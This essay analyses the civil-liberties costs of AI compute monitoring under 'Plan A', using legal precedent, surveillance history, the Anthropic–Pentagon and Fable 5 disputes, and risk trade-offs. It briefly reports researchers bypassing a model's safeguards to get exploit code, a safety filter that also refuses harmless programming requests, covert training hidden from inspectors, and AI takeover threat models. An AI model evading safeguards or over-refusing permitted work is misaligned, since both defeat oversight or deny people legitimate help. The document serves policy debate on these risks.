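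None of this is ready to install. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved problems, such as whether the signal inside a cluster would need amplifying after the splitter diverts part of it. Cankaya wants pilot projects to start with equipment that would restrict existing data centres to inference.

### 1a3orn's objection to Plan A

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn objects that Plan A would give governments access to nearly everything people do, because so much of it would pass through AI. Without new open-weight models, people could not move their most demanding work to their own computers. He compares the taps to giving the government physical access to every file on a person's computer, and asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified.

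Under the hashing designs, inspectors would hold only fingerprints until the operator opened a record, so governments would not normally get the plain text that 1a3orn fears. But 1a3orn is right about what the physical access would make possible. A splitter copies the light whatever device is attached to it, so a government that replaced the hashing device with a recorder could read any traffic that was unencrypted at that point.

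Plan A's main protection for users is zero data retention (ZDR), under which an AI company does not store prompts and answers. By 1a3orn's account, the plan limits how much of the world's computing power may run this way:

| Treatment of users' data | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total if every cap is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Full ZDR | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic ZDR | 100 million | 0.1% |
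| No ZDR | 100 billion | 99.9% |

Only one part in a million would have full protection, and 1a3orn adds that only comparatively weak AIs could run there. He does not explain "probabilistic". One reader guessed that companies would delete exchanges with weak AIs and any other exchanges that software classified as unrelated to dangerous topics.

These figures come from a critic, but their scale is consistent with the plan's own scenario. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan, quotes a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If that number grew fourfold each year, the most the scenario allows, it would pass 100 billion in a little over two years. The protected share is also small against the 2032 US figure alone, with the full-ZDR allowance at one part in 50,000 and the two protected categories together at 2 per cent.

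A small share of computing power could still cover many conversations. If one H100 generates 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, 100,000 H100s would produce about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 800 words for each of 8 billion people. That would be enough for a good deal of casual chat, but not for AI agents that work all day on someone's business or election campaign, which are the uses that worry 1a3orn most.

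The caps probably exist because a company cannot show an auditor data it has deleted, so someone could hide forbidden training among the private chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations, and 100 million would need about 40 minutes. Under this design, giving users more privacy leaves inspectors less certain, unless traffic limits or zero-knowledge proofs can replace the stored records.

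1a3orn also objects that nothing in the plan would make either government respect ZDR. He calls the expectation that they would "a hope, which is not a plan". The plan has elaborate penalties for a country that leaves the deal, but none for one that stays in it and starts reading users' exchanges.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied beneath the essay. He argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives his group had considered, apart from a near-total halt to AI research. Under those alternatives, fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI, and the public would know less about how they trained it. He conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of inference under ZDR.

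This fits what he said that month in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the plan's research transparency should not extend to customers, who obviously want privacy when they talk to ChatGPT. If he is right that the plan can do without the tight caps, raising them could remove much of what alarms 1a3orn.

The concession would carry risks. Another reader expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if the open-weight ban were dropped. One author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that the defences the scenario describes for the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes. More private inference would also make cheating harder to detect, because a cheat could hide among more chips.

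The caps also weaken one of Scott Alexander's arguments. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he points out that OpenAI's staff already review alarming conversations, and says that only something like Plan A, with its zero data retention (ZDR) for consumer AI, would end this. If 1a3orn reports the caps correctly, the full ZDR guarantee would cover little beyond casual chat with weaker models.

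A more sympathetic reader asked whether Plan A would change much, since the US government could already, in theory, monitor conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers, and few people run models at home. 1a3orn replied that open-weight models also let medium-sized companies use their own servers, and let customers choose a provider that specialises in privacy. He compared this with strong encryption, which helps even people who don't use it. They can switch to it if they come under threat, and if enough others already use it, switching won't mark them as suspects. He thought open-weight models were unlikely to remain available throughout an intelligence explosion, but saw no reason to give up on them.

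Someone else pointed to a legal difference. The government can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. It has to give the company a reason, even if it's a lie, but it would not have to ask at all if it had its own access to the hardware.

### What the Fourth Amendment protects

American courts have not ruled on a compute-monitoring scheme. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, analyzes how existing precedents might apply. Under the Fourth Amendment, a search occurs when officials violate a person's actual and reasonable expectation of privacy.

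The main obstacle for users is the third-party doctrine, which says that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied it to the telephone numbers a person dials, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Appeals courts have since applied it to internet addresses, and Lu expects them to extend it to records of how much computing a customer bought and used.

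The doctrine has limits. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to mobile phone location records, partly because people can hardly live without a phone. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that customers kept a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails, even though their provider had reserved a right to look at them. Lu argues that encrypted data in the cloud deserves at least as much protection. Customers can in effect lock the container, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let them hold their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the cloud company even while the chips are processing it.

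The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagreed in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which has never given a text constitutional protection. Lu's side answers that anyone can learn a language, whereas an encryption key shuts other people out. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

A chatbot user is usually in a weaker position than the customers Lu has in mind, because the user holds no key and the AI company's machines must process the words in readable form. The email case is a closer comparison, but courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service amounts to consenting to a search, so a person's privacy may depend on terms they didn't read. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a user of Microsoft's cloud storage had consented in this way.

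The amendment also does not apply to a company that searches for its own reasons, so it would not ordinarily stop OpenAI from reviewing chats. But a company can become the government's agent if the law requires it to search. In 2020 an appeals court found that Google was not acting as a government agent when it scanned files for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. An AI company would have a much harder time making that argument if a statute required it to scan prompts.

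Appeals courts have split over whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed. The same question would arise if a classifier reported a suspicious conversation that nobody at the AI company had read.

### Reporting a number and handing over data

Suppose Congress considered two rules for cloud companies. One would require them to report any customer whose training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, giving the customer's name, the dates of the run and the total compute used. The other would require them to hand over the customer's training data so that officials could judge whether the model was dangerous.

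Courts would probably uphold the reporting rule. The company already keeps these records for billing, so the third-party doctrine would defeat most Fourth Amendment claims. The company might object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. But courts generally allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a count of operations would pass this test, and that courts would accept national security as a good enough reason to require it.

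The rule on training data would meet objections at each stage. The company does not normally inspect this material, so a court might treat the company as the government's agent when it does. The customer has a good claim to privacy, especially if the data are encrypted. If only the customer has the key, the company might have to write software to break its own encryption.

In Lu's view, ordering a company to build a back door would compel speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the encryption cases of the 1990s, and the back door would contradict the company's promises to customers. The government would have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu doubts that it could, because the back door would expose many customers to find a few dangerous projects, whose developers could add their own encryption.

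The free-speech argument is less secure than the one about searches. Some scholars say that code that merely performs a function is not speech. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a killer's iPhone, but investigators got into the phone another way before the courts could resolve the dispute. The free-speech claim also belongs to the company, so it does little to protect users if the company is willing to cooperate.

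Plan A's taps would change both arguments. If officials installed the equipment themselves, the company might not have to write any code, which would weaken its compelled-speech claim. But if officials read the traffic, they would be conducting the search themselves, so users would not need to prove that the company had acted as the government's agent.

A requirement to report what a model can do falls between these two rules. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. A company can count operations without seeing the model, but it can hardly judge the model's abilities without seeing it, and its judgement might not count as "purely factual". Lu recommends asking only for objective measurements, and accepts that this would make the regulation less useful. The size of a training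 run is weak evidence of what the model is for.

### Inspections of closely regulated industries

Companies also have Fourth Amendment rights in their premises, but weaker ones than people have at home. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without suspecting a violation if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan. A programme of routine data-centre inspections could work the same way. Ramez Naam's complaint about the spirit of the Fourth Amendment is therefore stronger as a political argument than as a prediction of what courts would do.

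In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors need no warrant. A 1987 case about a New York junkyard set the conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve it, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion as a warrant would. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Lower courts have added others, including drug manufacturing, to which Alexander compares AI chips.

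The 2015 case concerned a Los Angeles law that let police demand hotels' guest registers on the spot. The Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, and held that owners must have a chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. Data centres also lack a long history of close regulation. Congress could try to create a comparable system by licensing them, and the danger from advanced AI would help justify it. But the exception for closely regulated businesses rests on how much privacy the owner can expect, so it would more easily justify counting chips than reading the messages of customers, who never entered that industry.

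An agreement with China could not remove these limits, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for inspections under these limits. It lets international inspectors into American factories, but the 1998 law that implements it requires the government to get a warrant if the owner objects, and sets a higher standard for an inspection prompted by an accusation than for a routine one.

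### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Someone who cannot buy AI chips can rent them through the cloud, so officials have wanted cloud companies to identify their customers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose such rules in January 2021, at the end of his first term. In October 2023 President Biden added a requirement to report when foreigners train powerful models. The department's 2024 proposal covered both requirements. A report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, telephone number and internet addresses.

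Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but not the 2021 order. Lu still described the proposal as a draft rule that autumn. The proposal targeted foreign customers, but a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone's identity, so Americans would have lost some anonymity too.

Part of the idea has returned through export policy. The chip rules of January 2026, as Alexander describes them, extend identity checks to the customers of a chipmaker's customers, which would include people who rent chips from a cloud company. Chipmakers must also certify that buyers have promised not to disclose the weights of any AI trained on the chips without telling the US government. Unlike the identity checks, this condition affects the freedom to publish.

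### People under other governments

Most people whose prompts might pass through a tapped data centre could not rely on the US Constitution to protect their privacy. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. In 2008 Congress let intelligence agencies use American companies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target.

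Chinese users would have less protection from their own government. China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but makes exceptions for state security and criminal investigations, and its courts cannot strike down a statute. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Chinese officials could read users' prompts at a data centre even while American auditors confirmed that no forbidden model was being trained there.

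Europeans have stronger protection than Americans in some respects. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made telecommunications companies store records of everyone's calls and internet use, even though the law did not cover what people said. Such records get much less protection under the American third-party doctrine.

The reader who questioned 1a3orn's objection hoped that countries would compete to offer private AI. European governments would want to process state secrets without spying on one another, so they might audit their shared systems carefully. Private customers could use the same companies. 1a3orn doubted that Europe would offer foreigners the secure service it built for its governments, or that any large power valued privacy enough to compete over it.

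## Whether governments would keep monitoring within its stated purpose

Laws and technical designs can keep inspectors away from people's conversations only while governments leave those limits in place. Officials who run a monitoring system may find the limits inconvenient. Critics of Plan A therefore ask what would stop a later government from removing the limits and keeping the monitoring.

### The "nearby plan" argument

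A reader of 1a3orn's essay on Plan A argued that any plan that would reduce the danger from AI without concentrating power has a close variant, identical except that it gives more power to whoever carries it out. Those people would gain from switching to the variant, so the reader expects them to switch. The reader's example was Plan A without zero data retention. China might want a deal on chips, but it has no obvious reason to want American or Chinese companies to delete their users' conversations.

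Daniel Kokotajlo had already conceded that the two governments could begin with Plan A and move to a more authoritarian version, but he asked whether the same objection applied to the alternatives. It does, and it also applies to doing nothing. If governments leave the AI race alone, the winning company could break its promises, and so could a government that seizes the company. The reader largely agreed, and thought only a near-total halt to AI research would avoid concentrating power. But even a halt needs enforcement, and under MIRI's version officials would interview scientists.

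The objection that governments would expand monitoring beyond its stated purpose applies to every plan, but it can be stronger against some than others. A government with a register of chip owners would need new equipment, new staff and probably a new law before it could read anyone's chats, while one with taps on data centres might only need to change what the taps record.

The argument also assumes that the people in charge share one interest. A protection can survive if someone with independent power, such as a court or a rival state, would lose from its removal. The reader thought a very attentive public might also insist on protections, but doubted that it would. Past monitoring programmes give some evidence of how often anyone has succeeded in preserving protections.

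### Bank reports

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to help investigators find tax evaders and criminals who hid money. The Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in 1974, and in 1976 it ruled that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over their bank's records. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that lets customers contest many federal requests for their records, but the law exempts the reports that the 1970 act requires.

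The reporting system kept growing. In the 1990s banks also had to report suspicious transactions, without telling the customer. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress added counterterrorism intelligence to the act's purposes. Inflation also widened the reporting requirement without a vote, because the original $10,000 threshold was equivalent to about $73,000 by 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2024 that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 per cent. Investigators had looked at only about one report in 20. In the 2023 fiscal year, businesses filed 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity.

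The clearest abuse came from a rule meant to protect the reports. Since 1986 it has been a crime to split up deposits to stay below the reporting threshold, even if the money is honestly earned. Tax investigators used this law to seize money from small businesses. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of 278 investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in 91 per cent of them. The tax agency had changed its policy in 2014, and Congress limited such seizures by law in 2019. These changes stopped this abuse about three decades after the 1986 law, but left the reporting system intact.

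A fixed threshold for AI chips would widen in the same way, but in years instead of half a century.

### Telephone records

After the 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. From 2006 the agency relied on a section of the Patriot Act that let investigators obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry. After hearing only the government's side, the secret court that supervises intelligence gathering accepted that everyone's records were relevant because the agency needed them all to find the few that mattered.

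In 2009 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules by checking new phone records every day against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. The judge imposed stricter controls, but the collection was still going on when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed it in June 2013.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in January 2014. It found no significant intentional misuse, but it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Patriot Act had never authorised the collection. Congress ended the collection the next month, leaving the records with telephone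 companies and requiring the NSA to get a court's approval for each search.

Even the replacement program collected 534 million phone records in 2017 from orders covering 40 targets, because it reached the contacts of the targets' contacts. The NSA shut it down after finding that companies had sent records the agency had no right to receive, and Congress let its legal authority expire in March 2020. The oversight board reported that the program had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

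The stated purpose of the original programme hardly changed, since officials were looking for terrorists throughout, but the number of people the law allowed them to record grew. Compute monitoring could expand in the same way, because a promise to look only for dangerous AI would not by itself limit how many people's data officials collected to find it. The public learned of the programme from a leak, after judges and congressional committees had let it run for years.

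### Weapons inspections

International weapons inspections have often stayed closer to their purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit sites that governments have declared and compare what they find with the declarations. Site operators can negotiate how much inspectors see and may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection. In June 2018, member states voted 82 to 24 to let the convention's inspectorate identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. This expanded the inspectorate's mandate, but through an open vote in which states could object.

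The United Nations created a special commission in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That December the Security Council replaced the commission with a new one, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

The states that run the chemical weapons inspectorate must also admit its inspectors, so they have their own secrets to protect. Iraq had been defeated and had no say over its inspectors, and the commission that inspected it depended on a few powerful states for staff and intelligence. Plan A would be closer to the chemical convention, because the United States and China would have auditors inspect each other's sites.

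Shared control, however, mainly protects the parties that share it. Washington would object if Chinese auditors stole an American company's designs. It would have much less reason to object if Beijing used the equipment to read Chinese citizens' chats, and Beijing would have as little reason to object if Washington read Americans' chats. The "nearby plan" argument is strongest here, since both governments could drop zero data retention together without either cheating the other.

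### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that runs the AI may also refuse to help with surveillance, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and its terms for military work barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

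The word "lawful" mattered because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of every American's life. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported foreign intelligence work but said the company could not "in good conscience" drop the two limits.

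The Pentagon had set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. According to Amodei, the government had never applied the supply chain risk label to an American company before.

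Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely in its favour. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with the company it portrayed as a saboteur. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

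A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a security risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

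The government's supporters have a reasonable point about who should decide on military uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Few libertarians want private companies to direct the armed forces. But a department can prevent that by buying from another supplier, and Lin said it was free to do so. The question in court was whether the department could also try to cut the company off from business with everyone it dealt with.

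Several civil-liberties groups thought it could not. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the libertarian Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the classical liberal Dean Ball among those who filed briefs for Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Writing for the EFF, Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed Lin's decision but noted that she left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech.

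Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal was a weak barrier to surveillance. The limits on military use were only contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's refusal did bring the question before the public and judges, which an inspector's quiet objection inside a monitoring agency might not have done.

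### The restriction on Claude Fable

The government's other dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how officials can stretch an old power to cover AI, although it involved no surveillance. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans who could have kept access if it had known their nationality.

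Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could do the same. The government never published its order or its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order.

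The department used export law, which lets it tell a company by private letter that particular exports need a licence. It often does this for chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained how the department had departed from its advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

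The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, following what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) described as a review of its security concerns. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable future models and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

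The episode supports both sides of the argument over Plan A. As the AI Futures Project says, the US government can already stop a company from offering a model, without any new monitoring system. But Séb Krier's fear that officials would misuse such powers also looks more realistic, because the government acted through a private letter that relied on a new reading of an export law. The correction was fast, but it came from negotiation. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, and wants a statute that requires a transparent and fair process.

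### OpenAI and the police

The complaint about the Canadian shooting is the opposite, that a company already monitoring its users told the authorities too little. OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without calling the police, and the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, followed in February 2026. Afterwards the company told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and would now report such an account.

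British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that it should have warned the police. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). She also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

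OpenAI has resisted these demands. It went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In November it asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

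A libertarian can support a request for one killer's records, made after the crime and open to challenge in court, and still object to routine reports on living users. But the lawsuits may encourage routine reports. A company risks being sued if it fails to report a future killer, and it usually loses little by filing an unnecessary report. If a service with a billion users reported just one in 100,000 each year, it would send the police 10,000 names. Banks responded to similar incentives by filing millions of reports on suspicious customers. This pressure arose because a company could read its users' messages and had done so, and no AI treaty or government chip inspector played any part in it.

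### Alexander's baseline argument

Scott Alexander uses such cases to argue that people already accept much more surveillance than chip rules would add. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he says that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He finds it bizarre to call a rule that AI chips should be in secure data centres dictatorial. He also expects most of Plan A's drawbacks to occur even without the plan, sooner and for worse reasons.

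The sandwich example is an exaggeration, since banks screen for sanctioned people and countries and do not report every purchase from an Iranian. But he is right that registration would add little to existing surveillance. A register of AI chips would mostly list companies, while American businesses file about 57,000 cash reports a day, many of them about individuals. His argument also counters the claim that Plan A is uniquely oppressive.

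The history of those bank reports weakens Alexander's conclusion, though. He treats them as a baseline that people have accepted, but they grew to their present scale through inflation, new purposes and a terrorist attack. If people cite the reports to show that chip rules are minor, a later government could cite the chip rules to show that taps are minor, and each step can look small. Alexander comes close to admitting this when he predicts that governments will ban open-weight models for some trivial reason.

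New surveillance may also reveal more when a lot of surveillance already exists. Amodei warned about records that are harmless separately but revealing together. An official would learn almost nothing from adding the serial numbers of Google's chips to a file on a private citizen, but adding the citizen's conversations with a chatbot would help explain the purchases, journeys and calls already in it. The baseline argument therefore works for step 1 on the scale of intrusiveness but fails for step 5, where existing surveillance makes the new kind more dangerous.

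Private companies do some of the baseline monitoring. Anthropic requires companies that use Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get past the safeguards. If a government later wanted those records, Anthropic would already have collected them for safety reasons.

### Safeguards with a record of working

Precise limits have worked best. The 2015 telephone law required a specific search term, and the 2019 law on bank deposits specified which money tax investigators could not seize. The vague term "relevant" allowed officials to collect everything. A chip law could list which numbers inspectors may record, forbid them to collect prompts, and raise its threshold automatically as hardware improves.

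Courts have helped when they heard from both sides in public. The secret court heard only from the NSA, and it corrected breaches of its rules but accepted the programme itself. The appeals court also heard from the American Civil Liberties Union and found the programme unlawful, but its ruling came nine years after the secret court had first approved the collection. Anthropic's two cases show that judges may also defer to the executive when it invokes national security.

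Public reporting has a good record when it includes numbers. The 2008 law on collecting foreigners' messages also lets the FBI search those messages for Americans' names. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that the bureau had misused this or related data about 278,000 times, including in searches for protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. By official counts, the bureau's searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,000 in 2022 and about 5,500 in 2024, after it tightened its rules. Compute inspectors could likewise publish how many records they open and why.

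Expiry dates are less reliable. One ended the NSA's telephone programme, but only after the agency had given it up as useless. Congress renewed the 2008 law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and in 2024 it widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. An expiry date forces a debate, but an agency that can point to a frightening threat usually wins it. An agency that monitored compute would have that advantage for as long as people feared superintelligence.

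Shared control has done more to protect states from each other than to protect individuals from states. Plan A could better protect individuals if outsiders with an interest in privacy, such as civil-liberties groups or the courts of several countries, also had to approve any change in what the equipment records. Neither government has an obvious reason to offer them a veto, and it would be easiest to demand one before the equipment is installed.

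## How people weigh AI catastrophe against lasting tyranny

Nobody can guarantee that a monitoring system will be used only for its intended purpose, or that AI will be safe without one. People who accept both points still disagree about monitoring because they differ over which danger is more likely or worse.

### A simple comparison

Suppose monitoring would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by C percentage points and raise the chance of a lasting tyranny by T points. If tyranny is k times as bad as catastrophe, monitoring is worth its risk when C > k × T.

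Two people might both expect monitoring to halve the chance of catastrophe and add 2 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. One might put the chance of catastrophe without monitoring at 20 per cent, and the other might put it at 1 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe without monitoring | Fall if monitoring halves it | Rise in the chance of tyranny | Monitoring is worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|
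| 20% | 10 points | 2 points | tyranny is less than 5 times as bad as catastrophe |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 2 points | tyranny is less than a quarter as bad as catastrophe |

They agree completely about governments, so an argument about official abuses would not affect their disagreement. If they think AI catastrophe and lasting tyranny are equally bad, the expected benefits of monitoring equal its expected harms when the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent.

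Real estimates differ even more. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". If the race carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, the plan would remove 35 points of it. If the plan also raised the chance of tyranny by 2 points, he should support it unless tyranny is more than 17 times as bad as catastrophe. Ramez Naam, by contrast, says in the exchange reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that he profoundly disagrees with people who think runaway AI is a greater risk than China's present oppression of millions. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that anyone who shares Naam's view should obviously oppose the plan.

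The 2-point figure is an assumption. Bryan Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent covers a thousand years, and there have been no world governments from which to calculate a rate. The value of k also depends on which catastrophe and which tyranny a person has in mind. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave survivors who could rebuild, and most dictatorships have ended within a lifetime. Comparing extinction with an ordinary dictatorship, or a permanent world dictatorship with a bad cyberattack, largely determines the answer.

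The comparison leaves out lesser harms, such as the loss of privacy, which would occur even if tyranny never came. It also assumes that it is acceptable to trade one risk against another. A libertarian who believes that nobody may search innocent people without suspicion, whatever the expected benefit, would reject the comparison altogether.

### When unmonitored AI would concentrate power

Monitoring might also make tyranny less likely. Suppose an unmonitored race has a 6 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, because one company or government gets superintelligence first and uses it to take over. If monitoring halved that risk but added 2 percentage points of new risk, the total would fall to 5 per cent. Even someone who saw only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe should then support monitoring, whatever the value of k. If the unmonitored race had only a 2 per cent chance of ending in tyranny,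 monitoring would raise the total to 3 per cent. On these assumptions, monitoring reduces the risk of tyranny only if the unmonitored risk is above 4 per cent.

Kokotajlo thinks the race is very dangerous because one to three companies could take over most jobs while choosing their AIs' values in secret, and a slight bias in their chatbots could swing elections unnoticed. If training were public, as Plan A requires, people could check an AI's values much as they read the ingredients on packaged food.

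But the plan would leave some routes to tyranny open. In its scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a public dividend. Kokotajlo himself worries that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Spreading AI among ten companies would not restore those citizens' power to strike or withhold taxes.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also warns that Plan A could make a Chinese global dictatorship more likely. Before the deal, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's compute and China 8 per cent. By 2040, under Plan A, their shares are 35 and 20 per cent, and Chinese companies can read American research. If the deal then collapsed into a race, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today, and a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator.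 Forethought still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship.

### How much protection Plan A's authors expect

The assumption that monitoring halves the risk of catastrophe may be too generous, because monitoring can fail. Plan A estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a covert project would reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040, and a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. If these risks were independent, the plan would have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding both.

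The estimate for covert projects is fairly low because they would have little compute. An author explained below the AI Futures Project's launch announcement that, in one branch of the scenario, a hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them work on AI research. The scenario suggests that China would not find cheating worthwhile at such poor odds. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain from signing the deal and cheating even if the hidden project failed, because the deal would still slow the United States. Poor odds may therefore deter cheating less than the authors expect.

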